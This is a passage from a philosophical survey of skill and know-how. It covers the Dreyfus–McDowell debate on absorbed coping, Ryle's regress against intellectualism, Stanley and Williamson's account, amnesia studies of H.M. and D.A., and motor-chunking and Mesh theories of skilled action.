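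In a presidential address to the American Philosophical Association in 2005, Dreyfus agreed with Sellars but accused McDowell of the opposite mistake, the "Myth of the Mental". Sachs (2014), in a review of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, describes this myth as the view that rational mindedness pervades all our experience. Dreyfus compared human abilities to a building. Absorbed coping, which adults share with infants and other animals, is the ground floor and supports the upper storeys, where people reason. He thought McDowell had described only the upper storeys.

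McDowell answered in 2007 that a concept can be as specific as *this* and need not be a general rule that someone applies after stepping back from the situation. In his example, a woman who catches a frisbee realises a concept of a thing to do, which means that she has an idea of something to do, perhaps only "catch this", and does it. She need not deliberate, and she does not make the catch by realising further concepts of how to move her arm and fingers. A dog can catch a frisbee too, but McDowell says it has no concept of what it is doing. The woman's catch differs because, described as a catch, it is something she can have reasons for.

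Dreyfus (2007), in *Response to McDowell*, admitted that he had wrongly assumed that McDowell's concepts must be general and that McDowell thought the mind works best when detached from action. He now agreed that they both regard skilled people as involved in what they do, but he distinguished involvement from absorption. His example, from Martin Heidegger, is a person using a hammer. If she notices that it is too heavy for the job, she is using a situation-specific concept. When the work goes well, she does not notice the hammer *as* anything and just hammers. Dreyfus says she is not aware of herself then either, and he quotes Jean-Paul Sartre's report that when he runs after a streetcar, "there is no I". McDowell, by contrast, holds that an implicit "I do" accompanies every action, as Kant held that an "I think" can accompany every thought.

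Dreyfus also questions McDowell's reasoning. People exercise a capacity on particular occasions, so the player's ability to think about her strokes does not show that she exercises it in all of them. Gehrman and Schwenkler quote a similar point from Sean Kelly, who compares philosophers like Searle to a child who thinks the refrigerator light is always on because it is on whenever he looks.

McDowell can answer this comparison because he can appeal to how people act, as well as to what they notice when they attend to their actions. Suppose a stray ball rolls onto the court during a rally, and the player checks her swing because she knows that the point no longer counts. Her understanding of the rules affects her swing although she had not been thinking about them. McDowell could say that this understanding was operative all along, as a smoke alarm is working before there is any smoke. Dreyfus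 would say that she was merely able to use it, or that stopping for a stray ball is one more trained response. Dreyfus's first answer differs from McDowell's mainly over when to call a capacity operative.

### Knoblauch's throw

Dreyfus and McDowell both discuss Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball infielder who lost the ability to throw reliably to first base. Dreyfus believes Knoblauch began to think about his throwing and could no longer be absorbed in it. In *The return of the myth of the mental* (2007), he allows that monitoring one's own activity is invaluable for learning and solving problems, but says it reduces an expert to competence at best. He argues that McDowell cannot explain why, because if the same sort of conceptual content is present whether or not a player is monitoring his throw, monitoring should make no difference.

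McDowell's explanation relies on the idea of a basic action. When Knoblauch was playing well, throwing to first base was a basic action for him, something he could just do. The movements of his elbow and wrist were parts of the throw, not separate things he set out to do. Later he tried to turn these movements into basic actions, and he began to throw badly. McDowell adds that even if Knoblauch paid no attention to his good throws, he knew that he was throwing to first base to get a runner out. On this reading, his throwing failed because he attended to the parts of the throw, not because he had a concept of it.

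Dreyfus said he was convinced this could explain Knoblauch's disorganised throwing, but he still maintained that normal monitoring, even an awareness that things are going well, is enough to break an expert's flow. By conceding the case, he lost his most vivid evidence that thought and skill are incompatible, and was left with a general claim about attention that experiments can test. Van Grunsven (2010), in *Two Forms of Deliberation*, notices another gap in his argument, between the cases in which reflection interferes with skill and the conclusion that rationality is never at work in absorbed coping.

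McDowell concedes less, but he accepts that a theory of human agency must make room for people acting in flow, who may not attend to what they are doing. He also accepts that skilled people do not exercise a concept for each subsidiary movement.

The philosopher Barbara Montero, a former professional ballet dancer, doubts that thinking was Knoblauch's problem and points out that he never said it was. She describes dancers who deliberate about how to respond to the music and whisper instructions such as "stretch-lift-whoosh" to stay focused. Knoblauch's difficulties could have had many causes, so Dreyfus and McDowell each offer only a possible diagnosis.

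Montero's essay appeared in *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World*, a 2013 volume edited by Joseph Schear, in which Dreyfus and McDowell also restated their positions. Dreyfus renamed the error he attributed to McDowell the "Myth of the Pervasiveness of the Mental". He said that absorbed people merge with a field of attractive and repulsive forces, so that no distance remains between mind and world for concepts to bridge. McDowell accused Dreyfus of a "Myth of the Mind as Detached", the assumption that all use of concepts is like detached reflection. He also discussed Dreyfus's example of fast chess, claiming that an absorbed master knows what he is doing and can explain why he made a move.

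### What "conceptual" still excludes

McDowell holds that concepts can be at work without words, deliberation or attention, but only if the person can take up the content in reasoning. This requirement means that not everything a person does counts as conceptual. Someone who sees a shade of colour that she cannot name may still remember it and judge later that a curtain matches it, so her experience meets the requirement. The edge detection in her visual system does not meet it, and neither does the field of forces that Dreyfus describes. Schear argues that such a field contains no distinct objects that a person could keep in mind and recognise again, and so gives her nothing to reason about. McDowell's claim that absorbed coping is conceptual could therefore be false, and it is false if Dreyfus has described such coping correctly.

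It is harder to say how much of a skilled performance meets the requirement. A reviewer of *Mind, Reason, and Being-in-the-World* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects that the reasons experts can reliably give are banal, such as "I was trying to get him out". These do not explain why someone threw exactly when and how he did, and if Dreyfus is right, a more detailed explanation will be a reconstruction after the event. Experts can also be mistaken about what they do. Many cricket batsmen have been sure that they keep their eye on the ball, but experiments show that they do not.

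McDowell could say that the player has a concept of her whole stroke as "hitting it like this", and that the stroke supplies the details. How much this explains depends on what she can do with the thought. If she can recognise the same stroke tomorrow, or understand her coach when he says it would fail against a taller opponent, she has a concept of it in McDowell's sense. If "this" merely refers to whatever her arm did, the concept explains nothing about how she did it. Her choice of target easily meets McDowell's requirement. The last few degrees of wrist angle probably don't, although Dreyfus thinks such fine adjustments are what make her an expert.

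Joseph Rouse suggests that McDowell and Dreyfus are answering different questions. He takes McDowell to ask whether we can assess a performance by rational standards, and Dreyfus to ask whether the performer is actually using concepts. Both could then be right about a chess master who recognises a position by patterns he cannot describe, since there are still reasons for and against his move. This reading makes McDowell's view easier to defend, but it gives up his claim that the master's conceptual capacities are operative while he plays.

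### Skilled animals and infants

McDowell makes his claim about mature human beings only. He says that the frog literally becomes informed about moving specks, and he does not regard other animals as machines. He therefore can't hold that all perception requires concepts, or that all skill does, since a dog that has learned to catch a frisbee is skilled. Hornsby distinguishes humans from other animals more sharply. She assumes that explanations of other animals' behaviour do not cite needs, desires, intentions and beliefs, which is hard to accept about a dog that fetches its lead because it wants a walk.

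Dreyfus thinks the woman has the same basic skill as the dog and can also reason. McDowell denies that her skill is the dog's skill with reasoning added. Following Heidegger and Hans-Georg Gadamer, he holds that other animals only inhabit an environment, whereas people are oriented towards a world. He thinks this orientation changes even people's unreflective responses. The woman may move towards the frisbee much as the dog does, but what she sees is something she can describe, remember and give as a reason.

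Infants pose a further problem. A one-year-old who grabs a rolling ball cannot give reasons, so McDowell has to class her with the dog. By the age of ten she can explain why she ran for a catch, but there was no particular day when one kind of skill replaced the other. McDowell can answer that a gradual change may still produce a real difference. Aristotle's account of moral upbringing, which McDowell and Dreyfus both discuss, offers a model of such a change. As Van Grunsven explains, a child first acts considerately to gain rewards, then comes to enjoy acting that way, and can eventually examine and endorse her habits.

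Dan Zahavi rejects both views in *Mindedness, mindlessness and first person authority*, his chapter in the 2013 volume. According to Sachs, he argues against Dreyfus that absorbed coping must involve a first-person point of view, since otherwise nobody could describe what it is like. He also argues against McDowell that this point of view does not require concepts or language, so there is no reason to call other animals merely "protosubjective". If Zahavi is right, the dog and the infant can be subjects of what they do without being able to give reasons for it. McDowell could still explain what is special about the skills of people who reason, but not what those skills have in common with a dog's.

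### Answering for a stroke

Van Grunsven argues that McDowell, unlike Dreyfus, can explain why people are responsible for what they do. Her argument concerns *phronesis*, Aristotle's term for the practical wisdom of someone who sees at once what a situation morally requires. Dreyfus says that such a person's actions are outside the space of reasons. Van Grunsven replies that we could not then hold him accountable for his outlook, because he could not examine it critically. She prefers McDowell's thin notion of deliberation, on which someone can choose an act as a case of doing well without first stepping back to work out what to do.

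This argument is stronger for morality than for tennis. In a passage that Van Grunsven quotes, Aristotle says that the products of a skill need only turn out well, whereas a just act also requires that the person knows what he is doing and chooses it for its own sake. Even so, a coach may ask a player why she went down the line when she could have lobbed, and expect an answer.

Dreyfus says that his coping is his own, and that he takes responsibility for it, because he can break it off. But a dog can break off a chase when its owner calls, and nobody expects it to justify having started. Dreyfus also grants that an "I" always plans and initiates the overall action, such as going for a walk, even if no "I" appears in the movements that make it up. A player can therefore answer for trying to win a match, but it is less clear how she can answer for a particular shot.

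Gehrman and Schwenkler recognise the worry that Dreyfus's experts resemble iron filings near a magnet, and try to answer it for him by describing two drives to work. On Monday the driver is relaxed, shifts smoothly and judges the yellow lights well. On Tuesday she is arguing with her spouse by text message, grinds the gears, and arrives at the office on a day when she should have gone across town. Both she and a passenger could tell the difference, and only Monday's drive is an example of expert coping. The example distinguishes skill from driving on autopilot, but it doesn't explain what it would be for Monday's driver to take a particular turn for one reason and not another.

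Dreyfus's player could tell her coach that the line was open, accept that a lob would have been better, and practise lobbing. She is therefore answerable if that requires only that she can assess her strokes and change how she plays, but if it requires that she was acting on her reason when she hit the ball, only McDowell's player is answerable. McDowell would then need to explain how a reason his player was not thinking about affected how her arm moved, or treat this as a question about what enables her to act and leave it to scientists.

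## The view that skill depends on knowledge of facts

Perhaps the player's reason affected her stroke through her knowledge that a ball hit down the line would pass the server. Intellectualists consider such knowledge central to skill and hold that knowing how to do something is, or depends on, knowledge of facts. It is the whole person who knows facts, so if intellectualists are right, a full explanation of her return has to include what she knows, however her brain stores it.

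### Ryle's regress

The British philosopher Gilbert Ryle attacked intellectualism in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). He distinguished knowing *that* something is true (for example, that Caracas is the capital of Venezuela) from knowing *how* to do something (for example, dance salsa). On the usual reading of Ryle, knowing how is an ability, or a set of dispositions to act intelligently. He pointed out that nobody can turn a stupid player into a clever one just by telling him truths about the game.

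Ryle's best-known objection is that intellectualism leads to an infinite regress. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge How* sets out the steps. Suppose a player can return a serve intelligently only if she first considers some fact about how to return serves. She can also consider facts well or badly, since she might pick one that is irrelevant to this serve. To do it well, she would first have to consider another fact about which facts to consider, and so on without end, so she would never hit the ball.

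Intellectualists reply that people use knowledge without considering it. Someone leaving a room turns the doorknob because he knows that this opens the door, even if he doesn't think about it. Ryle's supporters can answer that he must at least know how to use the fact. But if using knowledge always takes further know-how, then using know-how does too, and Ryle's own view faces the same regress.

Brian Weatherson's more recent version of the regress argument is harder to dismiss. A tennis player knows many facts about the game, and part of playing intelligently is using the right one at the right moment. She need not do this on purpose. If selecting the right fact also takes know-how, and know-how is knowledge of facts, then she needs a second fact to select the first, and so on. An intellectualist can reply that her selection is evidence of know-how but isn't guided by any. That stops the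 regress, but it doesn't explain how she selects the right fact in a fraction of a second. Dreyfus at least offered an explanation, in terms of trained responses.

### Knowing a way to do something

Jason Stanley and Timothy Williamson (2001), in *Knowing How*, revived intellectualism with an argument about language. If María knows when to press a button, then there is some time at which she knows she can press it. If Efraín knows where to find churros, then there is some place where he knows he can find them. Stanley and Williamson see no reason to treat "how" differently from "when" and "where". On their account:

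A person knows how to do something if and only if, for some way of doing it, she knows, under a practical mode of presentation, that it is a way for her to do it.

A tennis player needs to know one way she herself could return a serve. She doesn't need to know every way of returning one, or how people in general do it.

Other languages complicate the argument. Russian has a verb for knowing how, *umetj*, that never takes a "that" clause or an embedded question. Intellectualists reply that if the Russian sentence correctly translates the English one, both are true in the same circumstances, whatever their grammar. This reply fairly defends their account of what the sentences mean, but grammar is weak evidence about what guides a player's arm, because people settled how to use the word "know" long before anyone studied motor control.

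The definition needs its last phrase because the rest is too easy to satisfy. A swimming instructor might point to someone in the pool and tell a beginner, "That is a way in which you could swim too." The beginner believes her, and she is right. He now knows, of a way to swim, that it is a way for him to swim, but he would still sink. *Practical Modes of Presentation* (Rusu 2025) gives a similar example from football, in which a person knows that she should kick the ball in a certain way but does not know how to score.

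A mode of presentation is a way of thinking about something. Suppose a player watches a blurred film of herself without recognising who it is. She may learn that the woman in the film drops her elbow without learning that she herself does. Both thoughts concern the same woman, but only the second will lead her to correct her swing. Stanley and Williamson hold that people can also think of a way of swimming under a practical mode of presentation. A beginner watching a swimmer thinks of her strokes only as something he sees, whereas she thinks of them in the way that guides her movements.

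Critics complain that nobody has explained what this practical way of thinking is. John Koethe suspects that it presupposes the know-how it is supposed to explain. If thinking of a stroke practically just means thinking of it as someone who knows how to swim does, the definition is circular. Glick (2015), in *Practical modes of presentation*, argues that appealing to such modes cannot solve the problem of the beginner who knows the fact but can't swim. Stanley and Williamson answer that the practical mode is no harder to describe than the way people think of themselves as "I", which philosophers accept. But that comparison shows only that there could be a special way of thinking linked to action, not that having it is a matter of knowing a fact.

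Stanley later tried to do without practical modes. He suggested that the instructor's sentence is true only if "could" means "could after training". To know how to swim, the beginner would have to know of a way he could swim in his present physical state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a counterexample from Glick. Mary, a good swimmer, loses her memory of how she swims, although her body has not changed. She would still drown even after watching a recording of herself and being told, truly, that this is how she can swim now.

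The philosopher Carlotta Pavese clarifies practical modes by comparing them to computer programs. A program breaks a task into operations that a particular machine can carry out. Similarly, a player represents a backhand practically if she represents it as a combination of parts, each of which she can already perform. A beginner may know the same list of parts, but the list won't help him if he can't perform some of them. This account avoids the circle because it explains the ability to play a backhand in terms of simpler abilities. But it also means that the player and the beginner differ partly in what they can do, as Ryle would have expected.

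### Whether skill itself is knowledge

Pavese goes further than Stanley and Williamson (2001) by holding that skills themselves are states of knowledge. In *Skills as Knowledge* (2022), Pavese and Beddor defend this view without relying on grammar. They argue that skilled actions are intentional, and that an agent's knowledge of the means to her end guides her intentional actions.

Pavese and Beddor give the example of a skilled archer whose hand slips, but whose arrow is carried into the bullseye by a gust of wind. He hits it neither skilfully nor intentionally. In another example, which they take from Katherine Hawley, Susie tries to annoy Joe by smoking. She always succeeds, but what annoys him is her tapping on the cigarette packet, which she does without noticing. Susie has a reliable ability to annoy Joe, yet she has no skill at it. Pavese and Beddor think this is because she does not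 annoy him intentionally, and that she does not annoy him intentionally because she doesn't know what she is doing that annoys him.

A true belief about the means is not enough for intentional action. Sam, locked in a room, enters his favourite ten-digit number because he irrationally believes it is the code, and by luck he is right. According to Pavese and Beddor, he does not enter the right code intentionally, because he does not know that the number is the code.

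Yuri Cath offers a harder case. Charlie learns to change a light bulb from a manual whose author filled it with false instructions, but a printing error happened to make the instructions for light bulbs correct. Cath thinks that Charlie knows how to change a bulb but that his belief about the method is too lucky to be knowledge. Pavese and Beddor reply that Charlie may have this knowledge after all. If the printer had made no mistake, Charlie would have read different instructions and formed a different belief, so he could not easily have held this belief and been wrong. They also cite an experiment in which most people judged that he did know.

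Skill may involve more than knowledge, even if knowledge guides every skilled action. Suppose two players aim at the same corner by the same method, and one hits it eight times out of ten while the other hits it three times. The first is more skilful, but it isn't obvious that she knows anything the other does not. Pavese can say that the first player has a better practical representation of the stroke, but then Pavese's claim that skill is knowledge depends heavily on the idea of practical representation, which critics of practical modes find obscure.

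In 2017, Stanley and Williamson proposed a new view, that skill is a disposition to acquire knowledge. They were answering Dreyfus's objection that facts a player already knows cannot explain how she deals with a new situation. On their new view, a skilled player facing an unfamiliar serve comes to know on the spot what would work. But this disposition is not itself knowledge of a fact, so their view is now somewhat closer to Ryle's. Dreyfus could also ask why practice must give a player new knowledge in each situation, and not simply the right response.

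### Erring on purpose and knowing how to begin

In *Motor skill depends on knowledge of facts* (2013), Stanley and the neuroscientist John Krakauer argue that a person can't have a skill without a good deal of knowledge, which is a more modest claim than that skill is knowledge. They begin by observing that people characteristically exercise their skills in intentional actions. It makes sense to ask a tennis player why she hit a drop shot, but not to ask someone why his gut contracted.

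Defenders of this view also borrow a point from Aristotle, who held that a skilled person can make mistakes on purpose. A doctor's knowledge of what heals also tells him what would make a patient ill. Ryle made a similar point about a clown, who trips and tumbles as clumsy people do, but deliberately and after much rehearsal. Sharp eyesight does not give a person this kind of control, since someone who looks at a table in good light cannot choose to believe that no table is there.

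Stanley and Krakauer explain a skilled person's control over whether to act by what that person knows. An archer can decide whether to shoot because she knows what she could do to begin, such as fitting an arrow to the bow. A sailor needs to know different facts on different days, because what he has to do to set off depends on the wind and the coast. They conclude that skill requires knowing what to do to begin, and that this is knowledge of facts.

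Reading seems to be an exception to the rule about deliberate error. A fluent reader can misread a sentence aloud on purpose, but she cannot choose to see the print as meaningless squiggles. Stanley and Krakauer could say that taking in the words is a perceptual ability and that only reading aloud is a skill. They make a similar point about languages when they observe that it is more natural to call someone skilled at speaking French than at understanding it. Defining skill this narrowly makes their claim easier to defend, but it excludes much of what people ordinarily admire in a good reader, or in a tennis player who reads the game well.

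Stanley and Krakauer also give too little support for their last step, from control to knowledge of facts. A deliberate miss shows that a player's aim affects her stroke, but that fits Ryle's view that she has a flexible ability to hit or miss as she chooses. Stanley and Krakauer have to assume that knowing what to do is knowing that something is so, which is plausible for an archer who could tell a novice to fit the arrow first but less plausible for whatever begins a return of serve.

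Stanley and Krakauer do not try to explain every improvement by knowledge. With practice, a player's movements also become smoother and vary less. Lior Shmuelof, Krakauer and a colleague gave the name "motor acuity" to this precision in carrying out a chosen movement. Stanley and Krakauer compare improvements in acuity to the way people get better at seeing small differences in the angle of a line, which can happen without their paying attention to the lines. In their view, people use knowledge to select an action, then make it more precise through practice. A high jumper who learns of the Fosbury flop, in which the athlete goes over the bar backwards, can choose a new action but must then develop acuity at it.

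On this view, skill has a personal-level part and a part that scientists can explain by changes in a person's motor system. Stanley and Krakauer also use the view to object to Dreyfus. They compare the expert he describes to a patient who gets better at a task but can't remember what it is.

### What amnesic patients can learn

The patient is Henry Molaison, known for most of his life as H.M. In 1953, when he was 27, a surgeon removed the hippocampus on both sides of his brain, along with surrounding tissue, to treat his epilepsy. The hippocampus helps people form new memories, and after the operation H.M. forgot events soon after they happened.

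The psychologist Brenda Milner had H.M. trace the outline of a star with a pencil while seeing his hand and the star only in a mirror. According to De Brigard's *Know-how, intellectualism, and memory systems* (2019), he completed 39 trials over three days. He became faster and made fewer errors, although on each new day he did not remember having done the task before. Many scientists concluded that the brain has a declarative memory system for facts and events, which H.M. had lost, and a separate procedural system for skills, which he had kept.

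Bzdak (2008), in *On Amnesia and Knowing-How*, uses the amnesic patient H.M. as a counterexample to Stanley and Williamson. H.M. improved from day to day at rotary pursuit, in which a person tries to keep a stylus on a spot on a turning disc. Bzdak argues that H.M. knew how to do this task without knowing, of any way, that it was a way for him to do it. Intellectualists cannot easily say that he knew it unconsciously, because people normally accept their unspoken beliefs when someone states them, but H.M. would deny that he had ever seen the apparatus.

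Larger studies seemed to confirm that such patients can learn. In *Sensorimotor skill learning in amnesia* (1994), Tranel, Damasio and colleagues tested 28 amnesic patients and 66 controls without amnesia. Fifteen of the patients had damage to the inner part of the temporal lobes, where the hippocampus lies, and 13 had damage to the basal forebrain. All 28 learned rotary pursuit normally. One patient, Boswell, had one of the most severe impairments in learning facts ever reported, yet two years later he had retained the skill as well as the controls.

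Stanley and Krakauer reply that the experimenters told H.M. what to do every time. He had the knowledge he needed while tracing the star, and he forgot it later. A tennis player who needed to be told before every match what a racket was for would not have the skill of playing tennis. In their view, H.M. gained motor acuity but no skill.

The reply is partly convincing. H.M. could not have begun without instructions, so his performance did not show that a person can do such a task with no knowledge of it. But if he received the same instructions each day, those instructions cannot explain why he did better on the third day than on the first. De Brigard notes that Milner and her colleague Suzanne Corkin knew he needed reminding and did not count the reminders as part of what they were measuring. To that extent, the disagreement is about whether to call what he gained a skill.

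Stanley and Krakauer also draw support from an experiment by Shumita Roy and Norman Park (2010). Stanley and Krakauer write of "patients", but De Brigard reports that Roy and Park tested only one patient, D.A., who had severe damage to both hippocampi, and six controls. The experimenters built 15 unfamiliar tools from a children's construction toy, ten for participants to learn and five as decoys. Each tool did a job, such as moving a plastic wheel down a path, that participants could not work out just by looking at the tool. Participants had three two-hour sessions, the second three days after the first and the third three weeks after the second.

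In each session, participants watched a video and a demonstration, then practised until they could use every tool without error. D.A. was as quick as the controls during this training. After a short delay with a distracting activity, the controls used the tools correctly almost 80 per cent of the time in the first session, but D.A. could not use them at all. The same thing happened in the second session. Stanley and Krakauer conclude that D.A. improved only while he had explicit instruction, and that he could not acquire the skill of using a new tool because he could not retain the facts.

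The third session weakens this conclusion. Before the final test, the experimenter placed the wheel, or whatever else the tool acted on, in the right position. D.A. then used the tools as quickly and accurately as the controls, without verbal instruction. He could also say what each tool was for and where the object should go, but he did no better on other memory tests. An intellectualist can say that the cue briefly gave him the knowledge he lacked. Alternatively, the position of the wheel may have prompted the right movement, as Dreyfus would expect, and D.A. may have answered the questions by recalling what he had just done.

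### De Brigard's case against both sides

De Brigard argues that the memory research does not refute intellectualism. The supposed refutation assumes that knowing how depends only on procedural memory, that knowing that depends only on declarative memory, and that the two systems are independent. H.M.'s results do not fit this division. At rotary pursuit, he stopped improving by the fourth session, at about half the level the controls eventually reached. In another task, he had to find a path through a ten-by-ten array of bolts by touching one bolt at a time. He had learned nothing after 215 trials and 2,877 errors, whereas controls needed 17 trials on average.

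H.M. also learned some facts. In a later test, he picked out 88 per cent of the names of people who had become famous after his operation, and he could give precise information about a dozen of them. Researchers have also found activity in the hippocampus when healthy people learn sequences of movements. Sixteen patients with temporary amnesia and small hippocampal lesions learned a finger-tapping sequence less well than controls until they recovered.

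De Brigard also doubts how much the study by Tranel and colleagues shows about the hippocampus. He says that only three of the patients had hippocampal damage on both sides, and that the paper averages their results with those of other patients. He adds that it reports no data from controls, although Tranel and colleagues' summary describes a comparison with 66 of them. These objections weaken the evidence about which brain structures are necessary for learning a skill, but they do less to explain away the case of Boswell, who could learn hardly any facts and kept his skill for two years.

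De Brigard then argues that if Stanley and Krakauer mean declarative memory by "knowledge", D.A.'s success in the third session counts against their view, because whatever let him begin did not become a lasting declarative memory. If they mean something else, as they say they do, it is unclear which experimental results would support or undermine their view. He concludes that experiments cannot decide between the two sides until philosophers define know-how and knowledge in terms that scientists can test.

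One could begin such a definition by asking what else a person can do with the information that guides her. If D.A. had known that a tool moves the wheel, he should have been able to pick that tool when asked for something to move a wheel, or to stop a friend from using the wrong one. If he could only make the right movement when the wheel was in place, he had something less than knowledge of a fact. Stanley and Krakauer make a similar prediction. They expect healthy people to outperform amnesic patients in the long run, even if both gain acuity equally fast, because healthy people can notice that a certain posture works better and remember to adopt it.

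### Knowledge that nobody can state

Many experts can't say what they do, and some are wrong about it, like batsmen who think they keep their eye on the ball. Skilled catchers make a similar mistake, since they don't realise that they flick their eyes ahead to where the ball will be. It seems odd to say they know that looking ahead is part of how they catch.

Stanley and Krakauer answer that putting knowledge into words is a separate ability, as Jerry Fodor had argued in 1968, so the best player need not be the best teacher. Ludwig Wittgenstein observed that a person can know how a clarinet sounds without being able to say it. Stanley and Krakauer describe a punch-drunk boxer who cannot explain how to fight a left-hander, but can throw the right punches and say, "This is how you fight a southpaw." If such sentences count as stating a fact, he can state what he knows, and if they don't, plenty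 of ordinary factual knowledge can't be stated either. For example, someone who sees the edge of a mysterious object can know that *this* is partly hidden with no other way to describe it.

A person can know something without being able to describe it, as the boxer does. But a single demonstration may not identify what he knows, because how he fights a left-hander includes what he would do if his opponent stepped back or dropped a hand. He shows only some of that on any one occasion.

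For the catchers, intellectualists can appeal to Robert Stalnaker's account of belief, on which believing something is, roughly, being disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if it were true. Someone who regularly catches balls by looking ahead is disposed to act as if looking ahead works. On this account, she therefore believes that it does, even though she also falsely believes that she never takes her eyes off the ball. But this standard is so loose that almost anyone with a reliable skill will have the matching belief. Ryle could accept that the catcher has "knowledge" in this sense, since it amounts to a disposition to act successfully.

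As with McDowell's concept of "hitting it like this", "knowledge" is more than a label if the person can use what she knows for something besides the movement itself. A player who knows that a low ball troubles her opponent can choose a slice over a topspin drive and advise her doubles partner to do the same, even if she has never put the fact into words. The catcher seems unable to make any similar use of whatever guides the eye movements.

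### Controlling a stroke already under way

Stanley and Krakauer chose the knowledge that a serve begins with throwing the ball up as the least controversial example of knowledge that a skill requires. They did not mean it to explain why a champion serves better than a novice, which it cannot do because both know it. They say that players can also use knowledge later, as when a player sees her opponent move and switches from a groundstroke to a drop shot. Experts also know more ways to begin and are better at telling which one suits the situation.

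Stanley and Krakauer's division between choosing an action and carrying it out precisely seems to leave out some of the control people have during a movement. Suppose a tennis ball bounces badly and the player adjusts her racket in mid-swing so that the ball still goes down the line. She has changed her movement to suit both the bounce and her aim, which is neither choosing a new action nor merely making her movement less variable. Ellen Fridland argues that knowledge of facts cannot fully account for this kind of control. Krakauer's own research suggests that such knowledge is not always responsible for it, since he and Pietro Mazzoni found that people adapt their movements to a disturbance even when this goes against what they intend.

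Pavese and Beddor reply that control is a sign of knowledge. They discuss a basketball player who catches every pass automatically. If he can adjust his movements to his goals and to what he sees and feels, he is in control and catches the ball intentionally, even though he does not think about the steps. If he would catch it even when doing so defeated his purpose, it is less clear that the catch is skilful. The example is a good reason to connect skill with goals, but it doesn't show that knowledge of a fact produces each adjustment. Dreyfus also thought that an absorbed player is in control, but he did not think such knowledge guides her.

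In later work, Pavese also allows for practical representations that do not involve concepts. These are motor representations, which represent an outcome or a movement in the format the motor system uses to control the body. In *Embodied savoir-faire*, Levy (2017) argues that intellectualism is only half right because of these representations. On his view, they have content and help make a skilled performance intelligent, but they are not propositional, so know-how typically requires both them and knowledge of facts. Pavese counts them as part of the practical knowledge that intellectualists need, while Levy counts them as an addition to it. Both views face the same difficulty as Webber's non-conceptual goals, which is to explain how a fact the player learns could change the motor representations that guide her racket.

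## Accounts that divide skill between a person's intentions and motor processes

A tennis player who learns that her opponent is slow to run forward may decide to play a drop shot, a soft stroke that lands the ball just over the net. Her decision depends on a fact about him, but how loosely she grips the racket and how far she angles its face depend on thousands of earlier strokes, and she could not put the grip or the angle into words. Several philosophers conclude that a skilled stroke needs both an intention and motor processes that no knowledge of facts could replace. They disagree about how much of the stroke's intelligence belongs to each, and they have to explain how the two work together.

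### Joining and dividing movements

Stanley and Krakauer separate choosing a movement from making it more precise. Fridland thinks this division leaves the movement itself too mindless. *Skilled Action and the Double Life of Intention* (Shepherd, 2017) quotes her claim that motor control in skill is "intelligent all the way down".

In *Longer, Smaller, Faster, Stronger*, Fridland supports her view with research on motor chunking, in which people come to perform a practised sequence of movements in groups. Someone who practises pressing keys in the order A B C A B C will usually end up pressing ABC quickly, pausing, and pressing ABC quickly again. Fridland attributes this to two processes: concatenation, which joins neighbouring movements, and parsing, which divides the sequence into groups. If practice only joined movements, people should end up pressing all six keys in a single run.

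Brain scans by Wymbs and colleagues (2012) suggest that joining movements and dividing sequences rely on different brain areas. When people joined movements, activity rose in the basal ganglia, structures deep in the brain that are important for habits. Part of the prefrontal cortex, which is important for deliberate control, was more active for sequences that were easy to divide. People with Parkinson's disease or a stroke in the basal ganglia have trouble joining movements, although they can recognise and report the sequences as well as healthy people. Many elderly people show the opposite. They get faster with practice but do not form the usual groups, and they are worse at reporting the pattern in the sequence.

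The divisions also persist with practice. After thousands of rounds, the pauses between groups are hard to detect, but they reappear when people do a second task at the same time. Limited memory does not explain the divisions, because people split even a sequence of four movements into two pairs. Fridland thinks the divisions make a skill flexible. A cyclist who sees traffic ahead can slow her pedalling without disturbing her balance or steering, which she could not do if practice had fused everything into one movement.

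This is good evidence that thought helps to shape a routine during practice, but weaker evidence that the routine is intelligent when someone performs it years later, because a routine can keep the structure that thought gave it without any further thought. Fridland needs evidence that performers can change a sequence more easily between groups than in the middle of one, and that the same is true of tennis strokes as well as key presses. The psychologist Willem Verwey suggests instead that people use the pauses to prepare the next group. Fridland replies that people would then make the groups as large as memory allows, but they might prefer small groups because these are easier to prepare.

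Fridland also appeals to an experiment by Liu and Todorov (2007), who moved a target after people had begun to reach for it. She takes the results to show that the motor system leaves an error uncorrected when it does not matter to the person's goal. Shepherd points out that people fell short of the target even when they had time to correct. People who were told to stop their hands at the target moved more slowly and hit it less accurately than people who were not. The motor system seems to have balanced accuracy against keeping the hand steady, and the instruction altered the balance. That supports Fridland's claim that motor control is sensitive to what a person is trying to do, but the participants' intentions gave the movement its goal.

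### Mesh and the mountain bike

Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain argue in their theory, Mesh, that thought and automatic processes work together in nearly all skilled action. Broadly, thought adapts the action to its context, and automatic processes handle most of its execution. In older theories, including Dreyfus's, thought stops being involved as a skill becomes automatic. In Mesh, automatic execution instead frees the performer to think about other things, such as strategy.

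In the earlier paper *Applying Intelligence to the Reflexes*, Sutton, McIlwain and colleagues (2011) describe a cricketer who has less than half a second to drive a ball arriving at 140 km/h through a narrow gap between fielders. His shot is as fast as a reflex, yet it depends on his experience of this bowler, the state of the match and the positions of the fielders. They conclude that such a shot must be minded in some way, even though he does not deliberate. But the cricketer knows most of what he needs about the bowler, the match and the fielders before the ball is released, so Dreyfus could explain the shot in the same way as the one Andrew Strauss planned.

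A tennis example shows more clearly what thought might contribute. In *Beyond automaticity*, Pacherie and Mylopoulos (2021) distinguish three things a skilled player is sensitive to: small sensory changes such as the spin of the ball, the situation as a whole, and her own strategy. Suppose Rafael Nadal decides to play aggressively from the back of the court. If he can then play either a drop shot or a deep backhand down the line, his strategy makes the backhand more likely. If his opponent defends better than expected, Nadal may change his strategy and draw the opponent to the net. Pacherie and Mylopoulos therefore reject a simple top-down model in which thought determines what the body does.

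In *Cognitive control, intentions, and problem solving in skill learning*, Christensen and Bicknell (2022) studied how thought works during fast action by examining Christensen's own learning as a mountain biker. He had ridden off-road for several years and on roads for many more, but his off-road technique was still a beginner's. Kath Bicknell, a highly experienced rider, taught him to ride rocky climbs and descents and to roll over logs. Her advice led to major changes in his technique, and he also switched to a different bike during the study.

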